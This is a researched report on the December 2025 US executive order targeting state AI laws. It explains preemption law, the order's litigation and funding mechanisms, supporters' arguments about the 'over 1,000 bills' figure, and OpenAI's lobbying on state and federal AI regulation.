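# How frontier AI companies responded to the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

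## What the December 2025 order says and how it came about

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he told federal officials to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court and to look for grant money they could withhold from states that pass such laws. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law to replace the state laws. The companies with the most at stake included the developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of them had already spent months lobbying in Washington over state AI laws.

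### Why a president cannot erase a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2019), distinguishes two forms. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law, or a court can infer that Congress meant to do so because federal rules occupy the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In both cases, judges look for Congress's purpose. A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation, but generally only if Congress has given it that authority.

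An executive order is a president's instruction to executive branch officials, and it can announce a policy and assign them tasks. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) wrote that a president alone generally cannot preempt state laws, and that the draft then circulating did not claim to. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point in a post quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, adding that Congress could in theory do so through legislation. State AI laws therefore stayed in force after the signing, and the law firm Gibson Dunn advised businesses to keep complying with them in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025).

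### The state laws in dispute

Most of the argument concerns three laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires reports of serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, as Morrison Foerster explained in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

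Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after the order. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version copies much of California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

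The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" AI systems and included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In April 2026, a court stayed its enforcement in a suit that both xAI and the Justice Department had joined (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026). The following month, Colorado adopted a narrower replacement (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

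### The order's working parts

The official text, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains seven instructions to officials.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days (January 10, 2026) |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
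| Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying certain broadband money to states with onerous laws, as far as federal law allows | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs" | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
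| All agencies | Work out whether they can attach conditions about AI laws to discretionary grants | None |
| The president's advisers on AI and on science | Draft a recommendation for a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The task force can sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. The first ground rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. It bars states from unduly burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that this doctrine limits state AI laws.

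Bullock thought the argument "legally meritless", at least against the laws that the draft singled out. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses over outsiders, and even supporters of the argument mostly concede that these AI laws don't. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule that growers pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike can still fall if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the only benefit at issue in that case was to the state's growers, and the Court noted that the rule was not a safety law. Bullock expected judges to let legislatures decide whether an AI safety law's benefits justify its burdens, though he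 conceded that the task force might win against some state law. Gibson Dunn, a firm that advises businesses, reached much the same view of the signed order, which makes it harder to attribute Bullock's reading to sympathy for the states.

On the second ground, Bullock observed that any company that believed federal regulations already preempted a costly state AI law could have sued on its own. As of November 2025, he knew of no such suit against the most notable of these laws.

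The order also threatens states' federal broadband money, which could put pressure on them even if no court strikes down a state law. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. The order targets the program's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states have paid for networks, which Bullock put at more than $21 billion. He considered this the part of the order most likely to change what states do. California and New York can afford to forgo the money, but a rural, conservative state with a small budget may not want to risk it, and a dispute could hold up payment for years even if the state eventually won. Gibson Dunn doubted that the sum would sway many states. When the order came out, it was unclear whether the Commerce Department could lawfully withhold the funds. In November 2025 a federal court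 in Rhode Island had ruled against the Transportation Department in a similar dispute, over tying grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement, but Bullock declined to predict how a broadband case would go.

The order's instruction on other grants is broader and vaguer. Discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. Agencies must consider requiring states that want these grants not to pass an offending law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for as long as the grant runs.

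The FCC and the FTC have less legal authority to draw on. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Bullock and Gibson Dunn both found nothing in its governing statute that would let it write disclosure rules for AI developers that override state law. The FTC's role depends on an unusual theory about deception. Suppose a state's discrimination law leads a developer to adjust how its model ranks job candidates. Gibson Dunn explains that, under the order's logic, the original ranking was "truthful," so the adjustment deceives consumers, which federal law forbids. The FTC could publish that view in a policy statement, but the statement would not have the force of law and could not preempt state law.

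The remaining route, legislation, is the only one in the order that could plainly displace state laws on a large scale, and it requires Congress to act. The advisers' recommendation may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. However, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, promised at the signing that the administration would leave such laws alone.

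### From the Senate vote to the signing

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress failed to act. In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. The moratorium had been "the top priority" for Microsoft, Meta and other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

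In November, House Republicans considered a second attempt through the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. While that effort was under way, a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked on November 19. The newsletter Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), the White House reportedly held the order back while Congress debated.

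The defense bill effort failed in early December. Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed preemption, as did Democrats. On December 8 Trump wrote on social media that the country needed "One Rulebook" for AI and that an order was coming that week (MLex, *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent*, 2025). He signed it three days later in the Oval Office and said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval". However, the order contains no federal approval process for AI models and no federal safety rule.

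The signed order keeps the draft's mechanisms almost unchanged. The clearest substantive change is the list of exemptions, which the draft lacked. Gibson Dunn attributed the addition to pressure from Republican-led states such as Florida that were working on their own AI laws. The final version also narrows the task force's targets to laws inconsistent with the order's stated policy, and it lets the Commerce Department identify state laws that help innovation as well as onerous ones.

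The rhetoric changed more. The draft, which *Rumored Trump EO* transcribes in full, attacked California's "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law", meaning SB 53, and blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". It also complained that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. The December 11 order dropped all of this, and the only state law it mentions specifically is Colorado's. Sacks still repeated the count of bills, which critics dispute, at the signing, and it appears in the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

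The removal of California's law from the draft probably matters less to the frontier companies than it seems to, because the Commerce Department must still look for laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the FCC must still consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Bullock interpreted the identical FCC provision in the draft as aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

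### Four kinds of reaction

A company could explicitly praise the order. It could support only the goal, by asking for one national standard or complaining about a "patchwork" of state laws without endorsing what Trump had signed. It could criticize all or part of the order, and might well do so while sharing the goal. Or it could stay silent, meaning that no statement on the order could be found in the company's own name.

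Support for a national standard is easy to confuse with praise for the order, because the order calls for one. But the order cannot create that standard. "Until such a national standard exists", the administration is to act against the state laws it finds most onerous. Someone who wants federal rules may prefer to keep the state ones until Congress has written them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, took roughly this position in July 2025. She co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, and in the statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also looked forward to a new federal framework. A company might also share the White House's aim but doubt the method. Axios, in *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), judged that the approach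 in the draft would have "far less teeth than legislation". Some who want a national standard also don't want the "minimally burdensome" one that the order describes.

Press reports from the week of the signing often leave unclear what individual AI companies said about the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that "tech firms" had indicated support for the order but named none of them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) presented the order as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, but quoted neither company on it. The lobbying is good evidence of what the two companies wanted before December and may suggest how they felt about the result, but it is not a statement about the order.

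A company's silence is even harder to interpret. The company might like the order but see nothing to gain from saying so while it still has to deal with state legislators, or it might dislike the order but not want to quarrel with the White House.

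## Who praised the order: investors, trade groups and the case they made

In the first days after the signing, the clearest praise for the order came from a venture capital firm and several trade associations. Some frontier developers belong to these associations, whose statements show how supporters argued for the order but not what any individual member thought.

### The first statements

Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, praised the order as a stopgap, writing that Trump's intervention "creates space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job". He added that lawmakers now "have to act", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

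Patrick Hedger, director of policy at NetChoice, an association of internet companies, applauded Trump in a release on the day of the signing "for ensuring America can lead the world in AI innovation". He also welcomed the order's attention to the First Amendment, on which NetChoice has litigated up to the Supreme Court, and offered to help the administration. But the release, *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, overstated the order's effect. It said that the order "would preempt" burdensome state rules and gives the FCC the task of developing transparency rules, though the order does neither.

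Gary Shapiro, chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association, praised the order just as warmly on December 11. He wrote in the association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025) that it gives innovators "breathing room" and lawmakers "the runway to craft smart national policy". Linda Moore, who heads TechNet, a network of technology executives, called the order "an important step" and said states would "still play a vital role".

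Other groups praised the order more narrowly. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump on December 11 "for working to address" the patchwork of state laws, praising the effort more than the order's methods. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council also welcomed the order, but it quoted the council's president, Jason Oxman, only as offering help with the recommendation to Congress. On December 12, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) put responsibility for a national framework on Congress.

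The evidence is weaker for the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *CEOs usually favor less regulation*, a Fortune newsletter (Brady, 2025), lists both among those who praised the order as necessary to compete with China, but quotes neither.

### Huang, Cook and the people Trump consulted

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, often appears in coverage of the order, but his known remarks predate it. On December 3, eight days before the signing, he warned that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt", according to Briefs Finance's *Nvidia's Huang Tells Trump He Supports Export Controls* (2025). TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that he also considered state AI laws a danger to national security.

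Huang met Trump that day and then Republican senators. The public accounts don't establish that he lobbied the president for the order. Huang said he and Trump discussed export controls on Nvidia's chips, according to Brown (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Huang appears not to have commented publicly on the signed order. Bloomberg Government's report on the signing cited only his earlier warnings.

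Trump said at the signing that he had consulted numerous technology leaders about the order. He indicated that one of them was Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who was visiting Washington that week, but Bloomberg Government did not report what Cook had advised. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), the official record, lists the people Trump mentioned, and Cook is the only head of a technology company among them. Trump may well have spoken to the leaders of OpenAI, Google or other frontier developers, but his remarks are not evidence that he did.

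Investors were more visible. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor and former Facebook executive, stood beside Trump at the ceremony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* quotes the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, calling Sacks, a venture capitalist, one of the order's "key authors".

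### The case for the order

Supporters began with the cost of complying with many sets of rules. In a Bloomberg interview the day after the signing, which Insurance Journal republished, Sacks said that states were "running in fifty different directions". A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so its lawyers have to check every new state law for different definitions, thresholds and deadlines, even when the law largely repeats an earlier one. This complaint has some independent support. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review of the 2025 state bills by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, described uncertainty over definitions as a "core challenge".

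Trump made the point less accurately when he wrote that companies would need "50 Approvals". California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to release a model. Moore and Shapiro both described state requirements as "conflicting" without naming two that conflict. New York and California do set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. A second set of rules does add costs, even when a company can obey both.

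Hedger, Crenshaw and Shapiro all stressed the burden on start-ups. Legal work is partly a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a small one. S&P Global reported that smaller technology companies were worried about state AI rules in the summer of 2025. The White House evidently liked this argument. Hendrix noted that the signed order describes compliance as harder "particularly for start-ups", a line absent from the draft. But the argument is weak against SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from publishing a safety framework. It works better against laws like Colorado's, which covered businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

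Some supporters also argued that the federal government should set the rules for AI. If a developer can't afford to build a separate model for each state, a California rule affects what people in Texas can use, even though Texans have no vote in California. Hedger therefore called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" for AI tools, and Shapiro said that AI innovation "doesn't stop at state borders". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, argued that splitting "core technical rules" among 50 states would be "self-sabotage". But Stout also told Route Fifty that states should keep their traditional powers over consumer protection, fraud, privacy and crime. That exception is large because states have written many of their AI laws as consumer protection.

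This seems a reasonable argument for Congress to act. It is weaker support for the order's lawsuits, since a state law can affect people in other states without violating the dormant commerce clause. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the order's constitutional theory was "flimsy" and "cooked up by venture capitalists".

Supporters also cited competition with China. Shapiro warned that China was "moving full speed ahead" to replace the United States as the home of AI breakthroughs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the contest "pass/fail". Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for a moratorium, said at the signing that the winner's values would shape AI everywhere and that he did not want those to be values of surveillance and central control. If the American lead is narrow and state laws slow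 developers down, even a modest delay could matter a lot, but none of the trade groups estimated how much delay state laws had caused or would cause.

Finally, supporters hoped the order would lead to a federal law. Crenshaw wanted Congress to "make permanent" a national policy, which an executive order can't do, because a later president can revoke it. The day before the signing, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise left open the possibility that Congress would "codify" parts of what Trump was attempting. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic representative from California, objected to starting with an order. She thought Trump could work with both parties on a federal standard if he wanted to deal with contradictory state laws.

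Supporters also wanted the order both to give companies "breathing room" and to lead to the law that McCune said Congress now had to pass. These goals may conflict, because companies with more breathing room need the law less urgently.

### What "over 1,000 bills" means

Nearly every version of this case cites the number of state AI bills. Moore wrote that states had introduced "more than 1,000 AI-related bills" in 2025. Shapiro put the figure at more than 1,200, with over 100 passed. At the signing, Sacks said that more than 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures and more than 100 had already passed, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) had already used the 1,000 figure in May to urge Congress to preempt state laws.

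The figure is about right as a count of bills. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted more, roughly 1,370 introduced by July 10, according to S&P Global. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's broad definition includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and state budget items that fund AI education.

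The number of bills is a poor measure of how much regulation AI companies face. Only about one in eight became law, and most of those laws put no obligations on companies that build or use AI.

| Main effect of the law | Number enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) | 67 |
| Imposes duties on private AI developers or deployers | 28 |
| Imposes no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 |
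| Imposes duties only on government use of AI | 22 |
| Total | 144 |

Most of the 28 laws in the second row concern deployers, which are businesses that use AI systems. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published in November, listed 26 laws. Sixteen applied to deployers, including a California law that lets customers of food delivery platforms reach a human being. Of the ten that applied to developers, six were narrow and mostly dealt with companion chatbots or with AI systems that pose as health professionals. The other four were broad, but only SB 53 was specifically about the safety of frontier models. It was the only frontier safety law that the thousand-odd bills of 2025 had produced by December 11. New York's RAISE Act became the second when Hochul signed it after the order.

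Other counts using different methods support the same conclusion. Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use, after excluding bills that mention AI only in passing or deal with matters such as elections and public education. Of those that would affect companies directly, governors had signed eleven by October and had yet to decide on nine. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills during the fight over the moratorium in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). He judged that roughly 40% were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. He guessed that at most about 40 proposed bills a year matter for frontier development, and he asked critics to identify actual contradictions between them.

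The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on technology policy in Trump's White House, also considered only a few dozen of the bills to be substantive regulation. His work there makes him less likely than Adler to be suspected of sympathy for regulation.

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies in April 2026, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers. Hayden also argued that the laws share so many concerns, such as transparency and safety, that they amount to an emerging consensus. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the count, because states can share concerns and still write rules that differ in expensive ways. Hayden did not reject federal preemption, provided that Congress tailors it properly.

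The supporters' number does reflect a trend. MultiState had counted 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, so introductions nearly doubled in a year. But the number of laws can overstate or understate their burden, because one demanding California statute could cost a frontier developer more than a hundred laws against deepfakes would.

### Doubts among other business leaders

Companies that use AI have their own reasons to want simpler rules, but they didn't all share the trade groups' enthusiasm. Seven business leaders spoke anonymously to Brady for the December 15 newsletter. None wanted a growing patchwork of state laws. One feared "a race to be the Delaware of AI", a reference to the small state whose corporate law attracts many companies.

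But all seven agreed that Trump could not override states' rights by executive order, and they wanted the rules to come from Congress, not the White House. An order of doubtful legality could add to companies' uncertainty about compliance until the courts resolve the challenges. A chief executive in California also questioned the argument about competitiveness, saying the state has "a lot of regulation and a lot of innovation".

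Some of the seven executives wanted protection from the large technology companies. "Rules can level the playing field", one told Brady, adding that setting standards in court costs more. This nearly contradicts the claim that state laws hurt small firms most, although both could be true of different laws. Seven anonymous executives are too few to represent American business, and people with doubts may have been more willing to talk. Still, they spoke more freely than companies do in press releases, and they wanted something closer to the federal law that the order calls for than to the lawsuits and funding threats that it sets in motion.

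## OpenAI: support for one national rule, and its statement that this takes Congress

Nine months before the signing, OpenAI told the White House that overriding state AI laws is a job for Congress. Brady's seven executives said the same after the signing. OpenAI made the point in a footnote to a document that asked for preemption. That document is a good starting point for judging whether the order gave OpenAI what it wanted.

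### The March 2025 submission

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on March 13 with 15 pages of proposals, signed by Chris Lehane, a former Democratic strategist who runs its lobbying. The proposals begin with state laws, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate".

Lehane (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, then the main federal body for AI safety. Companies that signed up would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities and work with agencies on testing. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption" from state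 rules on "frontier model security".

Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's lobbyists had urged the veto, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). OpenAI's letter to the bill's sponsor, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opposed the bill and supported federal regulation.

Companies would have had to do little in return. Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional", and the preemption proposal would have given the agency no power to block a model's release or demand changes to it. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Insurance Journal (2025), he said part of the incentive for cooperating should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than anything at the federal level.

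It is less clear how many state laws OpenAI wanted to preempt. Lehane complained about a "patchwork" of 781 AI-related bills and argued that state laws help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. But the preemption he requested covered only rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that took part. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary from later that month, observed that federal preemption could eliminate all 781 bills "instantly". A law limited to what Lehane requested would not have affected most of them, including any on deepfakes or hiring bias.

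OpenAI wrote in footnote 5, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." Lehane attached the footnote to the sentence about the "front door", not to the later request for preemption. The Commerce Department could set up a testing partnership on its own authority, but it could not excuse the partners from state law. OpenAI therefore knew that the White House could not grant preemption alone, so in practice it was asking the administration to support a bill.

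### The letter to Newsom and SB 53

By August 2025 the Senate had voted down the moratorium, and California's legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI now asked California for much the same relief. Its August 11 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant with its rules if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency.

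California would have kept its law and chosen to accept compliance with other rules as a substitute, so the plan would not have been preemption and needed no act of Congress. OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute.

The weak point in Lehane's proposal is that it let companies choose between the European code and a federal agreement. He wrote that the code imposed requirements similar to many that California was contemplating, which is a reasonable argument against duplication. But the federal option was narrower, since he described OpenAI's work with CAISI as evaluating models' capabilities related to national security. A company might have satisfied California through a federal testing agreement that included none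 of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports or whistleblowers.

Lehane did not name SB 53 in the letter, nor did OpenAI (2025) in a post about the letter the next day. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nonetheless read the proposal as an attack on the core of that bill and called it "regulatory arbitrage". Given the timing, the bill does seem the most likely target. In its post, OpenAI presented the dispute as a choice between "clear national standards" and a patchwork. It described this as its consistent position, citing Sam Altman's recent testimony to Congress. It also asked California to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules.

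Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Accounts of OpenAI's role in the bill differ. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that worked on the bill, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken it. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on the bill, but he also praised the company's later position on an Illinois bill, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as reflexive. Politico itself reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had "substantial input" into the California and New York laws and that the results largely matched the company's preferences. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

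OpenAI later praised the law, and in February 2026 Lehane called SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "landmark AI safety legislation." However, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026) reports that by that August the company was suggesting that California amend SB 53. OpenAI seems to have tried to shape the bill and then accepted the result as a workable model for other states.

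### A second request, weeks before the draft order

On October 27, 2025, about three weeks before the draft order leaked, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office again. Most of the letter is about electricity. Lehane wanted the country to build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, and he raised state AI laws only near the end.

There, Lehane (2025) repeated the trade he had offered in March. The government should encourage companies to work with CAISI, "including by working with Congress" to give participants protection from state laws. Congress's role, which he had put in a footnote in March, was now in the main text. He also slightly widened the category of state laws, from those on frontier model "security" to those on "security and safety". SB 53, which had become law the month before, fits that description, so OpenAI was asking for relief from a law it would publicly praise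 four months later.

Lehane also said states could serve as "laboratories for democracy" on child and teen safety, AI education and workforce training, while the federal government took the lead on national security.

He was more cautious about what would replace the state safety laws, writing that standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that federal regulation "should not outpace" them. If Congress had followed this advice, participating companies could have escaped state safety laws well before any binding federal ones existed, relying on voluntary testing in the meantime. People who worry about the risks of frontier models have good reason to object to that sequence, even if they agree that one national rule would eventually be better than several state ones.

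### What OpenAI said about the draft and the order

OpenAI, Altman, Lehane and Greg Brockman, the company's president, appear to have made no public statement about the November draft or the signed order.

Hoskins and Jamali (2025), in the BBC article *Trump signs order to block states from enforcing own AI rules*, reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. This means little on its own, since Trump signed the order late in the day and the reporters were writing to a deadline. It is more interesting that Lehane (2026) did not mention the order in *AI raises the stakes for national security*, an opinion article on the division of labor between Washington and the states that he published on February 13, two months after the signing.

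What Lehane wrote fits poorly with parts of the executive order. He wanted "one clear national standard for the most powerful AI systems", with states keeping control of consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. That division would leave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination to the states, but it was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. Lehane also praised California and New York for helping to create a "de facto national standard", although the White House had attacked California's law in the leaked draft. His model was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed while he was working in the Clinton White House.

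None of this is criticism of the order, and Lehane may have avoided the subject so that he could work with both sides. He was writing for Fox News, whose audience includes many Trump supporters, while OpenAI was dealing with Democratic governors in the largest states.

Some reports nevertheless counted OpenAI's leaders among the order's supporters. The Fortune newsletter that listed Altman as having praised it gave no quotation. LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025), published five days after the signing, stated that Trump had the support of "prominent Silicon Valley figures, including OpenAI President Greg Brockman", who believe that state regulation will create an untenable patchwork.

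The article doesn't quote Brockman or cite a source for his view. Another reason to doubt the article is that it groups Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with the president's allies based on a February remark that AI would be "the most profound shift of our lifetimes", which has nothing to do with state laws.

The most likely basis for the claim is Brockman's political spending. In August 2025, nearly three months before the draft leaked, Fortune (2025) reported that he was backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs formed to support AI-friendly politicians, and that the network would align itself with Sacks's approach to regulation. In September, Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. This spending is decent evidence that Brockman liked the administration's general direction on AI, but it doesn't show that he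 endorsed an order nobody outside the government had yet seen. It is even weaker evidence of OpenAI's position, because Brockman was spending "under his own name", according to *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*.

### Did OpenAI get what it wanted?

The Atlantic said that Altman had got what he wanted. Bloomberg Government similarly reported that the order "culminates months of lobbying" led by OpenAI and Google.

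Considerable evidence supports this reading. Trump justified the order with arguments that Lehane had been making since March, including the patchwork of state laws and the race with China. He told his advisers to draft the kind of federal law that OpenAI had been requesting, and told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard that could displace rules like those in SB 53. The advisers may not propose preempting child safety laws, which Lehane had also been content to leave to the states.

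But the order also differs from OpenAI's requests in ways that matter.

| | OpenAI's requests to the White House in March and October 2025 | The December order |
|---|---|---|
| Means of displacing state laws | An act of Congress | Lawsuits, threats to funding and possible agency rules, plus a recommendation for an act of Congress |
| State laws at issue | Those on the security of frontier models (in October, also their safety) | Any AI law that officials consider onerous or contrary to the order's policy, with some subjects exempt from the recommendation to Congress |
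| What a company does in return | Works voluntarily with a federal testing body | Nothing |

Lehane meant exemption from state law to draw companies into federal testing. The outcome in the last row would remove that incentive, because if the task force simply won its lawsuits, a developer that refused to cooperate with CAISI would benefit as much as one that cooperated. OpenAI might still welcome that outcome, since it would rather have relief without conditions.

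Footnote 5, which bears on the first row, shows that OpenAI understood the legal position, and the October letter shows that it still wanted legislation shortly before the draft appeared. It still did in mid-2026, when it wrote in its policy newsletter, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, that the country needs national standards "established through Congress". By September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was calling for mandatory federal safety requirements and promising to support state bills in the meantime.

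But the footnote doesn't show that OpenAI disliked the order. OpenAI could know that only Congress can preempt state law and still welcome the president's pressure on the states, which might discourage new state bills or persuade Congress to act. OpenAI had also shown in its letter to Newsom that it would seek relief from whichever government could provide it.

Bloomberg's report of "months of lobbying" is similarly hard to weigh because it does not specify whether OpenAI's lobbyists were asking for an executive order or for one of the two preemption measures Congress had considered during those months. The public documents all suggest that OpenAI wanted legislation, but what Altman or Lehane may have told the White House in private is unknown.

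On this evidence, The Atlantic's reading is about half right. Trump adopted OpenAI's view of the problem and its long-term goal, and the company probably welcomed that. But OpenAI had asked for a statute limited to frontier models. The order promised to draft a broader one and made legal threats against states, which OpenAI had not publicly requested.

### Whether the footnote helps states in court

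On December 8, the day Trump announced that an order was coming, National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's "admission" in footnote 5 would probably help anyone who challenged the order in court. The article considered it persuasive evidence that even the policy's main beneficiary thought the policy needed Congress.

The argument wrongly assumes that Trump would sign the kind of order the article was about, one that "purports to preempt" state laws by itself. The footnote therefore does not contradict the order he signed. It might even have given the White House a reason to include the recommendation to Congress.

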